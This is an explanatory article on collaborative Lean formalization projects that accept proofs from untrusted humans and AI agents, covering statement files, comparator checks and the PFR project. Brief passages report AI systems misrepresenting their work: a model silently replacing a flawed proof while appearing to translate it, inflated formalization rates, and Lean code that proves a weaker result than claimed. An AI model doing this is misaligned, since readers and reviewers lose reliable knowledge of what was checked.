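# Collaborative formalization projects that accept contributions from untrusted authors

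## How a proof checker lets strangers contribute

In a collaborative formalization project, people work together to formalize mathematics, which means turning its definitions, statements and proofs into code precise enough for a computer to check every step. Since 2023, several of these projects have accepted proofs from anyone on the internet, and from any AI tool, without first asking whether the sender is competent or honest. Such contributors are called untrusted authors because the project assumes neither their competence nor their honesty. Most of the projects use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software that checks the proofs people write in it).

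Large open collaborations are rare in mathematics. The main reason lies in how mathematicians normally make sure that a proof is right.

### Correctness among colleagues and among strangers

A typical mathematical collaboration has fewer than ten members, who often know each other and share most of their background knowledge. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle: the members discuss a problem, solve parts of it, merge their write-ups, check each other's work and revise, and then a journal's referees read the result. All the authors are jointly responsible for the whole paper. Terence Tao, a mathematician who started two of the projects below, writes in *Machine assisted proof* (2024) that a traditional collaboration rarely has more than about five co-authors, partly because each must trust and verify the work of all the others.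 The number of pairs of co-authors rises from 10 in a group of five to 1,225 in a group of fifty.

Even small groups rely heavily on personal trust. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) quotes the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky as saying that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail." This is tolerable among colleagues with a record of careful work. Fifty strangers in different time zones, who may lack a common mathematical vocabulary, have no such record to go by and produce too much material to read. One wrong lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one) can invalidate every result that depends on it.

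Mathematicians had tried open collaboration before without a proof checker. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, started the Polymath Project by inviting readers of his blog to solve a research problem together in the comments. Within six weeks dozens of contributors had the outline of a new proof. A later round, Polymath8, started from Yitang Zhang's 2013 theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000, and lowered that bound to 246. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective by the participants, describes perhaps a dozen or two active members and about fifty comments a day at the peak. The write-up of the first phase alone came to 163 pages, which no single member had needed to absorb during the research. People did the checking, including Gergely Harcos, who prefers to verify every line and acted as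 a kind of early referee. He also posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false.

Each new participant adds possible mistakes as well as ideas. The journalist Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that the only protection was a moderator who went through everything carefully. One moderator can manage this at fifty comments a day, but the project that Bolan and colleagues describe had 22,028,942 questions to settle. At one minute per answer, a moderator working full time would need more than 180 years to read them.

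### A very small theorem in Lean

Here is a Lean theorem whose proof is still missing:

```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the theorem's statement, that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The proof goes after `:=`, where for now there is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning, so other people can already use `swap_sum` in their own proofs while someone works on this one. According to the Lean reference manual, `sorry` relies on a special assumption from which anything follows. A finished theorem therefore must not depend on that assumption.

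A contributor completes the theorem by replacing one line:

```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The new line applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem already in Lean's own library, to a and b. If the contributor had picked `Nat.add_assoc` instead, which is about moving brackets in a sum, Lean would have reported an error and the theorem would have stayed unproved.

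Lean's elaborator translates the short line into a complete deduction in Lean's core logic, and the kernel then checks that deduction. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with only the minimum machinery needed to build and check such deductions. The elaborator is large and runs many kinds of search procedures, any of which may contain mistakes. A mistake does little harm, because the kernel still has to check the resulting deduction.

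An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice, but anyone can declare more. A contributor could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, so it matters that Lean tracks the axioms behind each theorem for people to audit, as The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains.

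Lean's users share a human-reviewed library, Mathlib, so that they don't have to build research mathematics up from the axioms each time. It covers most of an undergraduate curriculum and a growing part of more advanced mathematics. When Tao was learning Lean in 2023, he had to look up a Mathlib lemma to show that three numbers, each greater than 1, add up to at least 3, a step he would not have mentioned on paper. In the Scientific American interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao names such libraries, and better ways of searching them, among the changes that made formal mathematics practical.

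The remaining terms come from software development. A project keeps its code in a shared repository, usually on the website GitHub. Someone who has proved `swap_sum` opens a pull request, a proposal to change those lines in the shared copy. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a set of scripts that compile the project with the change included and run further checks. A maintainer, who has the right to alter the shared copy, then merges the change or refuses it. In slides from September 2025, Bolan and colleagues say the standard recipe for a collaborative formalization combines this workflow with an open discussion forum and a "blueprint" that divides the proof into small lemmas.

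### Why the author's reliability stops mattering for proofs

The case for letting strangers contribute to such a project starts from the fact that checking a proof is routine, however hard the proof was to find. Suppose an operation ◇ combines two elements into a third and obeys the law x = x ◇ y for all x and y. Then it also obeys x = x ◇ (y ◇ x). The proof is a single substitution, y ◇ x in place of y, which a program can confirm at once. Garrett Birkhoff proved that whenever one law of this kind implies another, some finite chain of substitutions shows it. But no algorithm can decide for every pair of laws whether such a chain exists, so the search for one may have no limit that anyone can state in advance, even though checking a given chain is a finite, routine task.

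In real projects, too, formal proofs take much longer to write than to check. About 20 people spent three weeks formalizing the proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and the finished code compiled in around half an hour. In 2024 Tao estimated that a correct formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as a correct informal one. Formalization moves the burden of establishing correctness from the person who receives a contribution to the person who sends it, which suits an open project.

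The kernel checks a statement and a deduction with no name attached, so the result is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a student or a language model. Tao saw early on that this makes proof assistants a natural filter for language models, because the plausible nonsense these models can produce does not compile.

Once a lemma has passed the proof checker, other contributors can rely on its statement without reading its proof, so they don't need to understand that part of the mathematics or know who supplied the proof. Tao told Scientific American that in an informal collaboration, by contrast, everyone has to know pretty much all the mathematics.

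Together, these points mean that a project can accept proofs without judging whether their author is reliable. As Tao says in the interview, "you don't need to trust them". This assumes that the kernel is sound and that nobody has found a way around it, and kernels have occasionally had faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes an honest attempt, where the risk is an innocent mistake, from a possibly malicious one, which may need additional checks.

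### What people still had to review

The argument covers only proofs. If a theorem's statement is wrong, or uses a definition that does not mean what its author intended, the kernel will certify a correct proof of the wrong statement. Bolan and colleagues say that human review is the only check against such mistakes. People also had to monitor the programs around Lean. Nobody has formally verified the CI scripts, and a bug in the code that generates the list of open questions could lead volunteers to work on spurious ones.

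The kernel also does not check whether code is well designed. The maintainers of the Equational Theories Project let contributors develop a correct but redundant theory of "free magmas" before realising that Mathlib already had one, and by then they did not think a rewrite was worth the effort. In every project run by people, maintainers still reviewed statements, definitions, scripts and design, so the checker replaced only part of the vetting. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025) describes the same split in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The team first made sure that the formal statements matched the informal text, and Isabelle then did most of the checking.

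### The Busy Beaver Challenge: the same change outside Lean

One project used both systems, first human vetting and then a proof checker. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a small table of rules. The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Proving this value requires showing that every machine of this size either halts within that number of steps or never halts. Removing redundant cases leaves 181,385,789 machines.

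Earlier work on such problems relied heavily on its authors' word. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1983 proof for four states settled the last machines by inspection of long printouts, "to the author's satisfaction". A 2003 attempt on five states left just 43 machines open, but its results were hard to confirm because it consisted of about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

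In 2022 Tristan Stérin opened the Busy Beaver Challenge, a website where anyone could work on S(5). Hundreds of people took part, most without an academic post and some anonymous. They wrote "deciders", programs that determine whether machines of a certain type halt. At first, people vetted each decider. A second contributor had to reproduce it independently and get matching results, and somebody had to write a proof that the method was correct.

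In spring 2024 a pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, settled a question that had been open for decades by releasing a proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. The proof incorporated most of the community's two years of work, along with many new ideas, and made the old vetting procedure obsolete. It runs to more than 27,000 lines, not counting imported parts, and an optimised version compiles in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Nobody had to vouch for mxdys before others could accept the result, because anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only one 121-line file, which contains the main statement and its definitions. Coq experts still reviewed the proof, partly to rule out that it exploited a bug in Coq.

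### The main projects

The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) project began on 13 November 2023, when Tao asked for volunteers to formalize a proof that he and three colleagues had posted four days earlier. The conjecture is, roughly, that a set whose elements have few distinct pairwise sums must be highly structured.

The Equational Theories Project followed in September 2024, with the goal of determining which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. More than fifty contributors completed the answer on 14 April 2025. Unlike the PFR volunteers, who had a finished proof to follow, they were producing new mathematics.

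In 2024, Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London received a five-year public grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Plus' *proof assistants part 2*, the original aim was to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s.

In 2026, AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own, began writing the proofs. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform where users set up formalization "missions" and anyone with an agent can contribute. Agents have also formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of the finite simple groups, and *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes the resulting code as too large for any one person to read, understand and check in full.

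## Fixing the statements before the work is opened to others

The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Before organisers open the project to strangers, they therefore have to write the definitions and target theorems, make sure these match the intended mathematics, and decide who may change them later.

### A plausible statement that is false

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Fermat project at Imperial College, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. Slightly rearranged, his code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

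```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line loads Mathlib, and `Prop` marks the definition as a mathematical statement. The definition says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean compiles this without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0.

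Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and the repair adds that condition:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Excluding only the case where all three numbers are 0 would not be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample too.

A false target is usually discovered eventually because nobody can prove it, but volunteers may spend weeks trying first. They may also use `sorry` to assume a false lemma and write correct proofs that depend on it. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice. If the organiser added the condition n < 3 by mistake to a theorem about n ≥ 3, no n could meet both conditions, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

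### A short file that contributors cannot edit

Organisers can guard against this by keeping the statements apart from the proofs. People whom the project trusts write the statements in a short file, take the definitions from Mathlib, and put `sorry` where each proof would go. For Fermat's Last Theorem the whole file could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
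    (hn : n ≥ 3) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  sorry
```

Contributors work in other files, one of which repeats the theorem with a real proof. The proof may use any amount of the contributors' own code. A program called comparator then checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

If contributors could edit the statement file, they could add a condition that makes the theorem easy, or leave the theorem's text alone and change a definition it uses. The code would still compile in either case, so the definitions in the statement should come from a library that the contributors don't control. Mathlib is large enough to cover many cases. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems in the library.

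The separation also leaves readers with much less to read. Anthropic's 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean, but a reader can see what the theorem states from a few lines like those above. Readers can skip definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the kernel checks every step that uses them.

All this assumes that the person who writes the statement does not benefit from making it easy. Rute (2025) pointed out on the Lean forum that comparator's design requires someone independent to write the statement file, and doubted that this is realistic. An open project can meet the condition if its organisers write the file before they invite proofs. The official Lean leaderboard for AI formalization follows that order. Anyone may propose a problem, but reviewers examine it carefully before they accept it, and solvers submit proofs for automatic checking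 only after that. Each problem's statement must rely mostly on Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup.

Fixing the statements was unusually easy in the Equational Theories Project. Bolan and colleagues took every law that uses the operation ◇ at most four times, up to relabelling, and asked whether one law implies the other for each pair. Once the organisers had defined "law" and "implies", a program could generate all 22 million statements.

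### The Palomar record of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

A public registry for theorems in this two-file format opened in August 2026. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and ICARM, a new institute at Carnegie Mellon University, incubated it. Lean's timeline credits the launch to Kim Morrison, who sits on the scientific advisory board with Tao and seven others. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* records claims from fixed versions of their source files, so later edits to a repository do not change what the registry has checked.

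The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project later prepared a record of this kind. *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, the project's description of its own code, describes four files. `Challenge.lean` contains six headline theorems from three papers, written only in terms of core Lean and Mathlib. `Solution.lean` proves each of them from the corresponding result in the main code. A third file lists the six theorems for comparator, and a fourth, `formalization.yaml`, explains in ordinary language where the results come from, how they correspond to the papers and what limitations they have.

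The first theorem concerns a set A of vectors made of 0s and 1s. If adding pairs from A gives at most K times as many vectors as A contains, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A cover A. Another theorem lowers the exponent from 12 to 9. The remaining four extend the result to certain other groups, to the integers, and to functions that approximately preserve addition. Each theorem has one deliberate `sorry` in the Challenge file, and the repository contains no others.

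The whole proof relies on Shannon entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a random quantity, and the project also proved versions of the conjecture stated in terms of it. These versions are missing from the record because Mathlib has no definition of Shannon entropy, so readers would have to trust or check the project's own. Readers of the six registered theorems don't have to do this, since entropy occurs only in the proofs.

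Palomar applies two checks. Comparator tests whether the solution proves exactly the theorems in the Challenge file. A language model then assesses whether the ordinary-language description appears to match those theorems, though its answer may vary between runs. Tao stresses that the two checks together fall well short of peer review, and Palomar's submission template warns that passing Comparator does not establish fidelity to a source. Palomar limits the Challenge file to 1,000 lines so that people can read it. It also permits definitions from two libraries besides Mathlib: a computer science library and Tau Ceti, whose code AI agents write. The registry prominently flags the use of either library because it adds to what readers must trust.

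### When Mathlib lacks the definitions

For some theorems, the definitions alone run to thousands of lines. One example is the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about which topological features of certain geometric spaces come from polynomial equations. A pull request to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean, uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib to state it. According to the Xena post, Mathlib still lacks, among other things, the cycle class map, which connects the equations with the topology. A Challenge file containing all this code would be ten times Palomar's limit.

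The classification of finite simple groups is another case. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from simple ones. As Cureton, Ilin and colleagues summarise the theorem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, a finite simple group either belongs to one of three broad kinds (the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type) or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof in October 2026. The company reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

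The formal statement is only a few lines long, but it depends on definitions of the groups it mentions. Its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, and the Xena post estimates that about 5,600 of them are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are still not in Mathlib. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them. Reading 5,600 lines is far less work than reading 43 million, but it requires a specialist in both Lean and group theory.

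Lean users had discussed this theorem two years earlier, when Carneiro and Commelin (2024) were looking at an older, human-written formal statement. Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs. Carneiro warned against definitions that are technically true but unhelpful, such as "the simple group of this order" followed by a very large number. Such a definition may single out the right group, but it doesn't show the reader how the group is built. It also makes the classification easier to prove, because working out a group's order is then enough to place it on the list.

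### Lean code that proves a different theorem

A Lean statement can be correct and still not be the theorem that readers think has been checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The Xena post reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

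One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily mistake it for the full conjecture. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also found that many of the release's written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways. Lean has therefore not checked the main theorems as the papers state them, though this does not show that they are false.

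In an open project, well-meaning contributors could leave the same gap by proving a result close to the intended one. A fixed statement file prevents this for the theorems it contains, because comparator rejects a proof of anything else. Someone still has to check that the file contains the right theorems.

### Ways to test a statement

The most direct way to check a statement is to have an expert read it. Buzzard considers this typically easy for someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics, and any such reader should spot the missing condition in the false Fermat statement. But Lean's conventions make it harder than it looks. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 1/0 as 0, so a formula copied exactly from a paper can change its meaning without any error message. Readers may also see what they expect to see, especially after thousands of lines.

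Language models can do some of this reading, but one large attempt went badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users' reactions. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as formalized and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized papers, says that humans must still verify that the written and formal statements match.

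Organisers can also check a definition by proving its known consequences. Substituting a few small numbers would have exposed the false Fermat statement. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves their orders and that they are simple. A wrong definition would be unlikely to give the right order. But different objects can share the tested properties. The orthogonal and symplectic families, for example, contain pairs of different groups with the same order, and Höhn had to count certain classes of elements to tell them apart.

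Proving the target theorem also tests its statement. Buzzard regards Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If someone had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The theorem asserts that every finite simple group is on the list, so a proof shows that nothing is missing, but not that everything on the list belongs there. A definition loose enough to include every group would make the theorem trivial. Höhn's results bear on this gap, although somebody would still have to prove that his groups are the same as Tau Ceti's. Organisers of a project on an open conjecture have no such proof and have to rely on the other tests.

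A second team can formalize the statement independently, and someone can then prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. For the classification of finite simple groups, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) is a candidate for the second version. It gives a human-written statement without proofs, and defines most of the six sporadic groups called pariahs by generators and the equations they satisfy. A proof of equivalence would catch slips that only one team made, but not a misreading that both teams shared or an error that both copied from the same paper. Two AI systems with similar training could easily make the same mistake.

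### Can any procedure guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee this in general. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and contains the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the sentence only makes sense if such an n exists.

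It can be extremely hard to determine whether the number in the textbook exists. The work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem showed that, for any computer program, one can write down a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. The number then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for every program, and neither could a machine that solved the halting problem, which asks whether a program halts on a given input. An automatic translator therefore cannot always determine whether the textbook's sentence has a faithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical text is harder than any computational problem.

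Compiling the translation doesn't help, as a simplified version of their example shows:

```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
```

The number n₀ is meant to be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because n = n + 0 for every natural number n. But `sInf`, which picks the smallest element of a set, returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore sets n₀ to 0 and r to 1, and it accepts the algebra even though the textbook's n₀ does not exist.

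They also show that a faithful statement does not guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1, with a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, as if it had translated the original. In OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, they found an estimate that uses four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean code. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct.

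The impossibility result matters less to a project's organiser than it may seem. It rules out a procedure that works for every possible text, but a project only needs somebody to check a few particular statements. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general, yet the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every machine on its list. A reviewer can ask for a proof that the set in the definition of n₀ is not empty, and send the definition back if nobody can supply one. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish translating a whole text from the easier problem of proving a theorem that someone has already stated faithfully.

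The reply depends on the number of statements staying small. A person can carefully read the six theorems in the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa record, but not the 45,000 declarations in Meta's textbook library. Organisers can keep the number down by fixing only the final theorems and the definitions they use. The intermediate lemmas can be left to contributors, because a badly stated lemma may waste a week of someone's work but cannot make the final theorem false.

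## Dividing a known proof into tasks: the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

When a proof already exists on paper, the organisers of a formalization know roughly which lemmas they need and can split the work among contributors. The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) project did this in about three weeks in 2023, while Kevin Buzzard watched closely to learn how he might run his Fermat project.

### The theorem

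The theorem concerns lists of n zeros and ones. Mathematicians write F₂ⁿ for the set of all such lists and add them entry by entry with the rule 1 + 1 = 0, so 011 + 110 = 101. The sumset A + A of a set A contains every sum of two elements of A. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023), a random set of k elements has a sumset of about k²/2 elements, because few sums coincide. A subspace is at the other extreme. It is a non-empty set that contains the sum of any two of its elements, so its sumset is no larger than the subspace.

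The theorem, the first of the six in the Palomar record, covers sets in between. By the theorem, if A is a non-empty subset of F₂ⁿ and |A + A| ≤ K|A|, where |A| is the number of elements of A, then at most 2K¹² cosets (shifted copies) of some subspace H with |H| ≤ |A| together contain A.

If A = {000, 001, 010}, its sumset is {000, 001, 010, 011}, so K = 4/3. The subspace H = {000, 001} is small enough, and two cosets, H itself and {010, 011}, contain all of A. The theorem allows up to 63. That is far more than such a small set needs, but the bound grows only as a power of K. Katalin Marton had conjectured a bound of this kind, and the best earlier result, from 2012, gave one that grows slightly faster than any power of K.

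The proof by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao replaces sets with random variables and their sizes with Shannon entropy. If a variable X takes values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H[X] is the sum of pᵢ log(1/pᵢ). A variable that takes N values with equal probability has entropy log N, so entropy can stand in for the size of a set. Entropy is also easier to adjust gradually.

### A definition that every lemma needed

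Tao announced the project on 13 November on Zulip, the chat forum for Lean users. In his opening thread, *Welcome!* (2023), he wrote that he was already confident in the 28-page paper and mainly wanted to learn how a collaborative formalization works. He expected the appendix on entropy to be the hardest part, although its mathematics is standard.

Mathlib had no definition of entropy, and Tao listed four levels of generality for one. The simplest, which covered random variables with finitely many values on finite probability spaces, was enough for this proof, but a more general definition would be easier to move into Mathlib later.

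Conditional entropy raised a harder design problem. H[X | Y] is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. The paper often proves an inequality for ordinary entropy and then says in one sentence that the conditional version follows. Tao had written his own class of probability spaces to support this step, but had run into trouble with Lean's type system. On 15 November Rémy Degenne, one of Mathlib's probability experts, posted an alternative that used only Mathlib's existing classes, in *mathlib-only approach to entropy* (2023). He included a proof of the chain rule, H[X, Y] = H[Y] + H[X | Y], to check that the definitions worked together.

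Tao liked it but asked whether people could derive conditional inequalities from ordinary ones without repeating long proofs. Degenne therefore made the probability measure an input to the definition. If an inequality holds for every measure, it also holds for the measure conditioned on Y = y, and averaging over y gives the conditional version. Tao estimated that 90% of the main argument used a single fixed measure, so Degenne made that measure the default to keep formulas short. The same day, Tao set aside his own files in favour of this version.

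It would have been hard to hand this work to strangers. Nearly every lemma in the paper involves entropy or something built from it, so there were no Lean statements to give out until entropy was defined. Changing the definition later could break finished proofs, and choosing a good one took detailed knowledge of Mathlib. Degenne wrote afterwards that none of his more than 5,000 lines of code concerned the main part of the paper.

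Organisers can sometimes postpone a definition. Adam Topaz told Tao that contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier Lean project, had put `sorry` in place of some definitions and stated lemmas about how those definitions should behave. The PFR project could do the same for uniform random variables. In *Update thread!* (2023), Tao named four lemmas that the rest of the proof needed, so others could use them while someone chose the definition.

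### The blueprint

By 15 November Yaël Dillies, who had recently set up a blueprint for another project, had a skeleton ready for this one. Tao began filling it in. The software came from Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Paris-Saclay. Authors write each entry in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, and add a few commands. A simplified entry looks like this:

```latex
\begin{lemma}[Bounded entropy implies concentration]
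  \label{bound-conc}
  \lean{prob_ge_exp_neg_entropy}
  \uses{entropy-def}
  Let $X$ take values in a finite set $S$. Then some $s \in S$
  satisfies $P[X = s] \geq \exp(-H[X])$.
\end{lemma}
```

The `\lean` command names the matching theorem in the code, and `\uses` lists the entries that this one depends on. A proof in ordinary mathematical language follows, with its own `\uses` list. When the Lean version of a statement or proof is ready, somebody adds `\leanok`.

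The software uses these commands to draw a chart with rectangles for definitions and ellipses for lemmas and theorems. An arrow runs from each item to the results that use it. A green border means the statement exists in Lean. A blue interior means the proof is ready to be formalized, and a green interior means it is finished. A dark green interior means everything the result depends on is finished too.

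Tao also created a stub in Lean for each entry, with `sorry` in place of whatever was missing, so volunteers could work in any order. The mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel claimed the final theorem on 23 November, when most of the lemmas behind it had not yet been proved in Lean, and finished his part four days later. Tao's *Outstanding tasks, version 5.0* (2023) added a corollary that computer scientists use. Arend Mellendijk finished deriving it on 3 December, two days before the proof of the theorem was complete.

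The *PFR Blueprint* contained far more detail than the paper, including even a lemma that H[X, Y] = H[Y, X]. Dillies worried that too many easy entries would make the chart less useful, but the detail helped people who had not read the paper. Floris van Doorn, an experienced Lean user, said afterwards that a Lean expert could write the formal proofs quite easily from the blueprint. Tao came to see it as a kind of pseudocode that people, for the time being, had to compile. Massot considers a vague understanding of the mathematics the main cause of slow formalization, and detailed blueprint entries reduce that vagueness.

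### One lemma from blueprint to finished proof

According to the lemma in the sample entry, a variable with low entropy must take some value with high probability. A fair coin has entropy log 2, and exp(−log 2) = 1/2, which is the probability of heads. The pen-and-paper proof is short. H[X] is the average of log(1/p) over the possible values, so at least one value has log(1/p) ≤ H[X] and therefore has probability at least exp(−H[X]).

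On 21 November Jonas Bayer, who knew probability theory and the proof assistant Isabelle but had little experience proving theorems in Lean, asked for a suitable task. Tao replied with a list of lemmas, starting with this one, for which he suggested a line of argument and named useful Mathlib results. He warned that many statements still lacked basic hypotheses, which contributors would have to find and add. Bayer claimed the lemma that evening.

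Five days later, two other people turned out to have also worked on the lemma, according to Tao's *Outstanding tasks, version 3.0* (2023). A pseudonymous newcomer, llllvvuu, had seen it on Twitter and tried it to learn Lean. Paul Lezeau had misread the list of claims and written a proof by accident. Bayer's version was incomplete, so he suggested using Lezeau's.

Lezeau's code still used `sorry` for two helper lemmas. One was the claim that −log x ≤ −x log x for x between 0 and 1. Tao noticed that the inequality was backwards, since at x = 1/2 the left side is about 0.69 and the right side about 0.35. Lean had not flagged the error because the helper lemma's proof was still a `sorry`. Lezeau posted a corrected argument within an hour, then found that the project already contained one of the facts he still needed. Early the next morning, Tao credited the lemma to all three contributors in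 his new list.

### Task lists on a chat forum

The list for Bayer grew into the project's main way of dividing work. The next list, *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), reached 22 items. Each item linked to a blueprint entry, and Tao usually added a comment on how hard it looked, which lemmas to combine or what was still blocking it. People claimed tasks by replying in the thread, first come, first served. Tao posted a new list roughly every 48 hours. Buzzard remarked that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had used nothing like this and that people there had mostly just talked about what to do next.

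Contributors could return a task without much explanation. Shreyas Srinivas claimed one for "an hour or so", expecting to give up, and released it 85 minutes later because it was past bedtime. Gouëzel then proved it. Contributors could also return part of a task. Kyle Miller reduced one lemma to an identity between two quantities and left the identity for someone else to prove. Tao encouraged this, and told contributors to put any fact they were stuck on into a separate lemma with `sorry` so that he could add it to the list.

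When someone held a task for a long time, it sometimes delayed other contributors. Dillies and Bhavik Mehta had claimed one of the harder lemmas, and on 24 November they were still thinking about its proof and did not expect to write code for another week. A different task needed only the lemma's statement, so Tao asked them to write that early. Three days later he wrote a provisional version himself so that van Doorn could start the other task.

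By 27 November volunteers had claimed every main task, and Massot asked whether anything was left for him. Tao suggested extending the theorem from finite to infinite groups and wrote a statement. Here is the corrected version, slightly rearranged:

```lean
theorem PFR_infinite {G : Type*} [AddCommGroup G] [ElementaryAddCommGroup G 2]
    {A : Set G} {K : ℝ} (hne : A.Nonempty) (hfin : A.Finite)
    (hK : Nat.card (A + A) ≤ K * Nat.card A) :
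    ∃ (c : Set G) (H : AddSubgroup G), A ⊆ c + H ∧
      c.Finite ∧ (H : Set G).Finite ∧
      Nat.card H ≤ Nat.card A ∧ Nat.card c < 2 * K ^ 12 := by
  sorry
```

The second condition in square brackets means that x + x = 0 for every x in G, and the set c contains the shifts. Here `hfin` ensures that A is finite, which Tao's draft did not do. `Nat.card`, which counts the elements of a set, returns 0 for an infinite set, so without `hfin` every infinite A would satisfy `hK` with both sides equal to 0. But finitely many copies of a finite H cannot contain an infinite set. *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* (2023) shows that Massot spotted the problem within minutes and proved the corrected statement the next day.

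### Who took part, and what they thought afterwards

On 5 December, 22 days after the opening message, Tao announced that Lean had accepted the theorem without any `sorry`. Quanta Magazine reports 25 volunteers, while Plus reports about thirty, some of them computer scientists or people who enjoyed puzzles. llllvvuu said Lean was the first way they had found to engage with mathematics since college.

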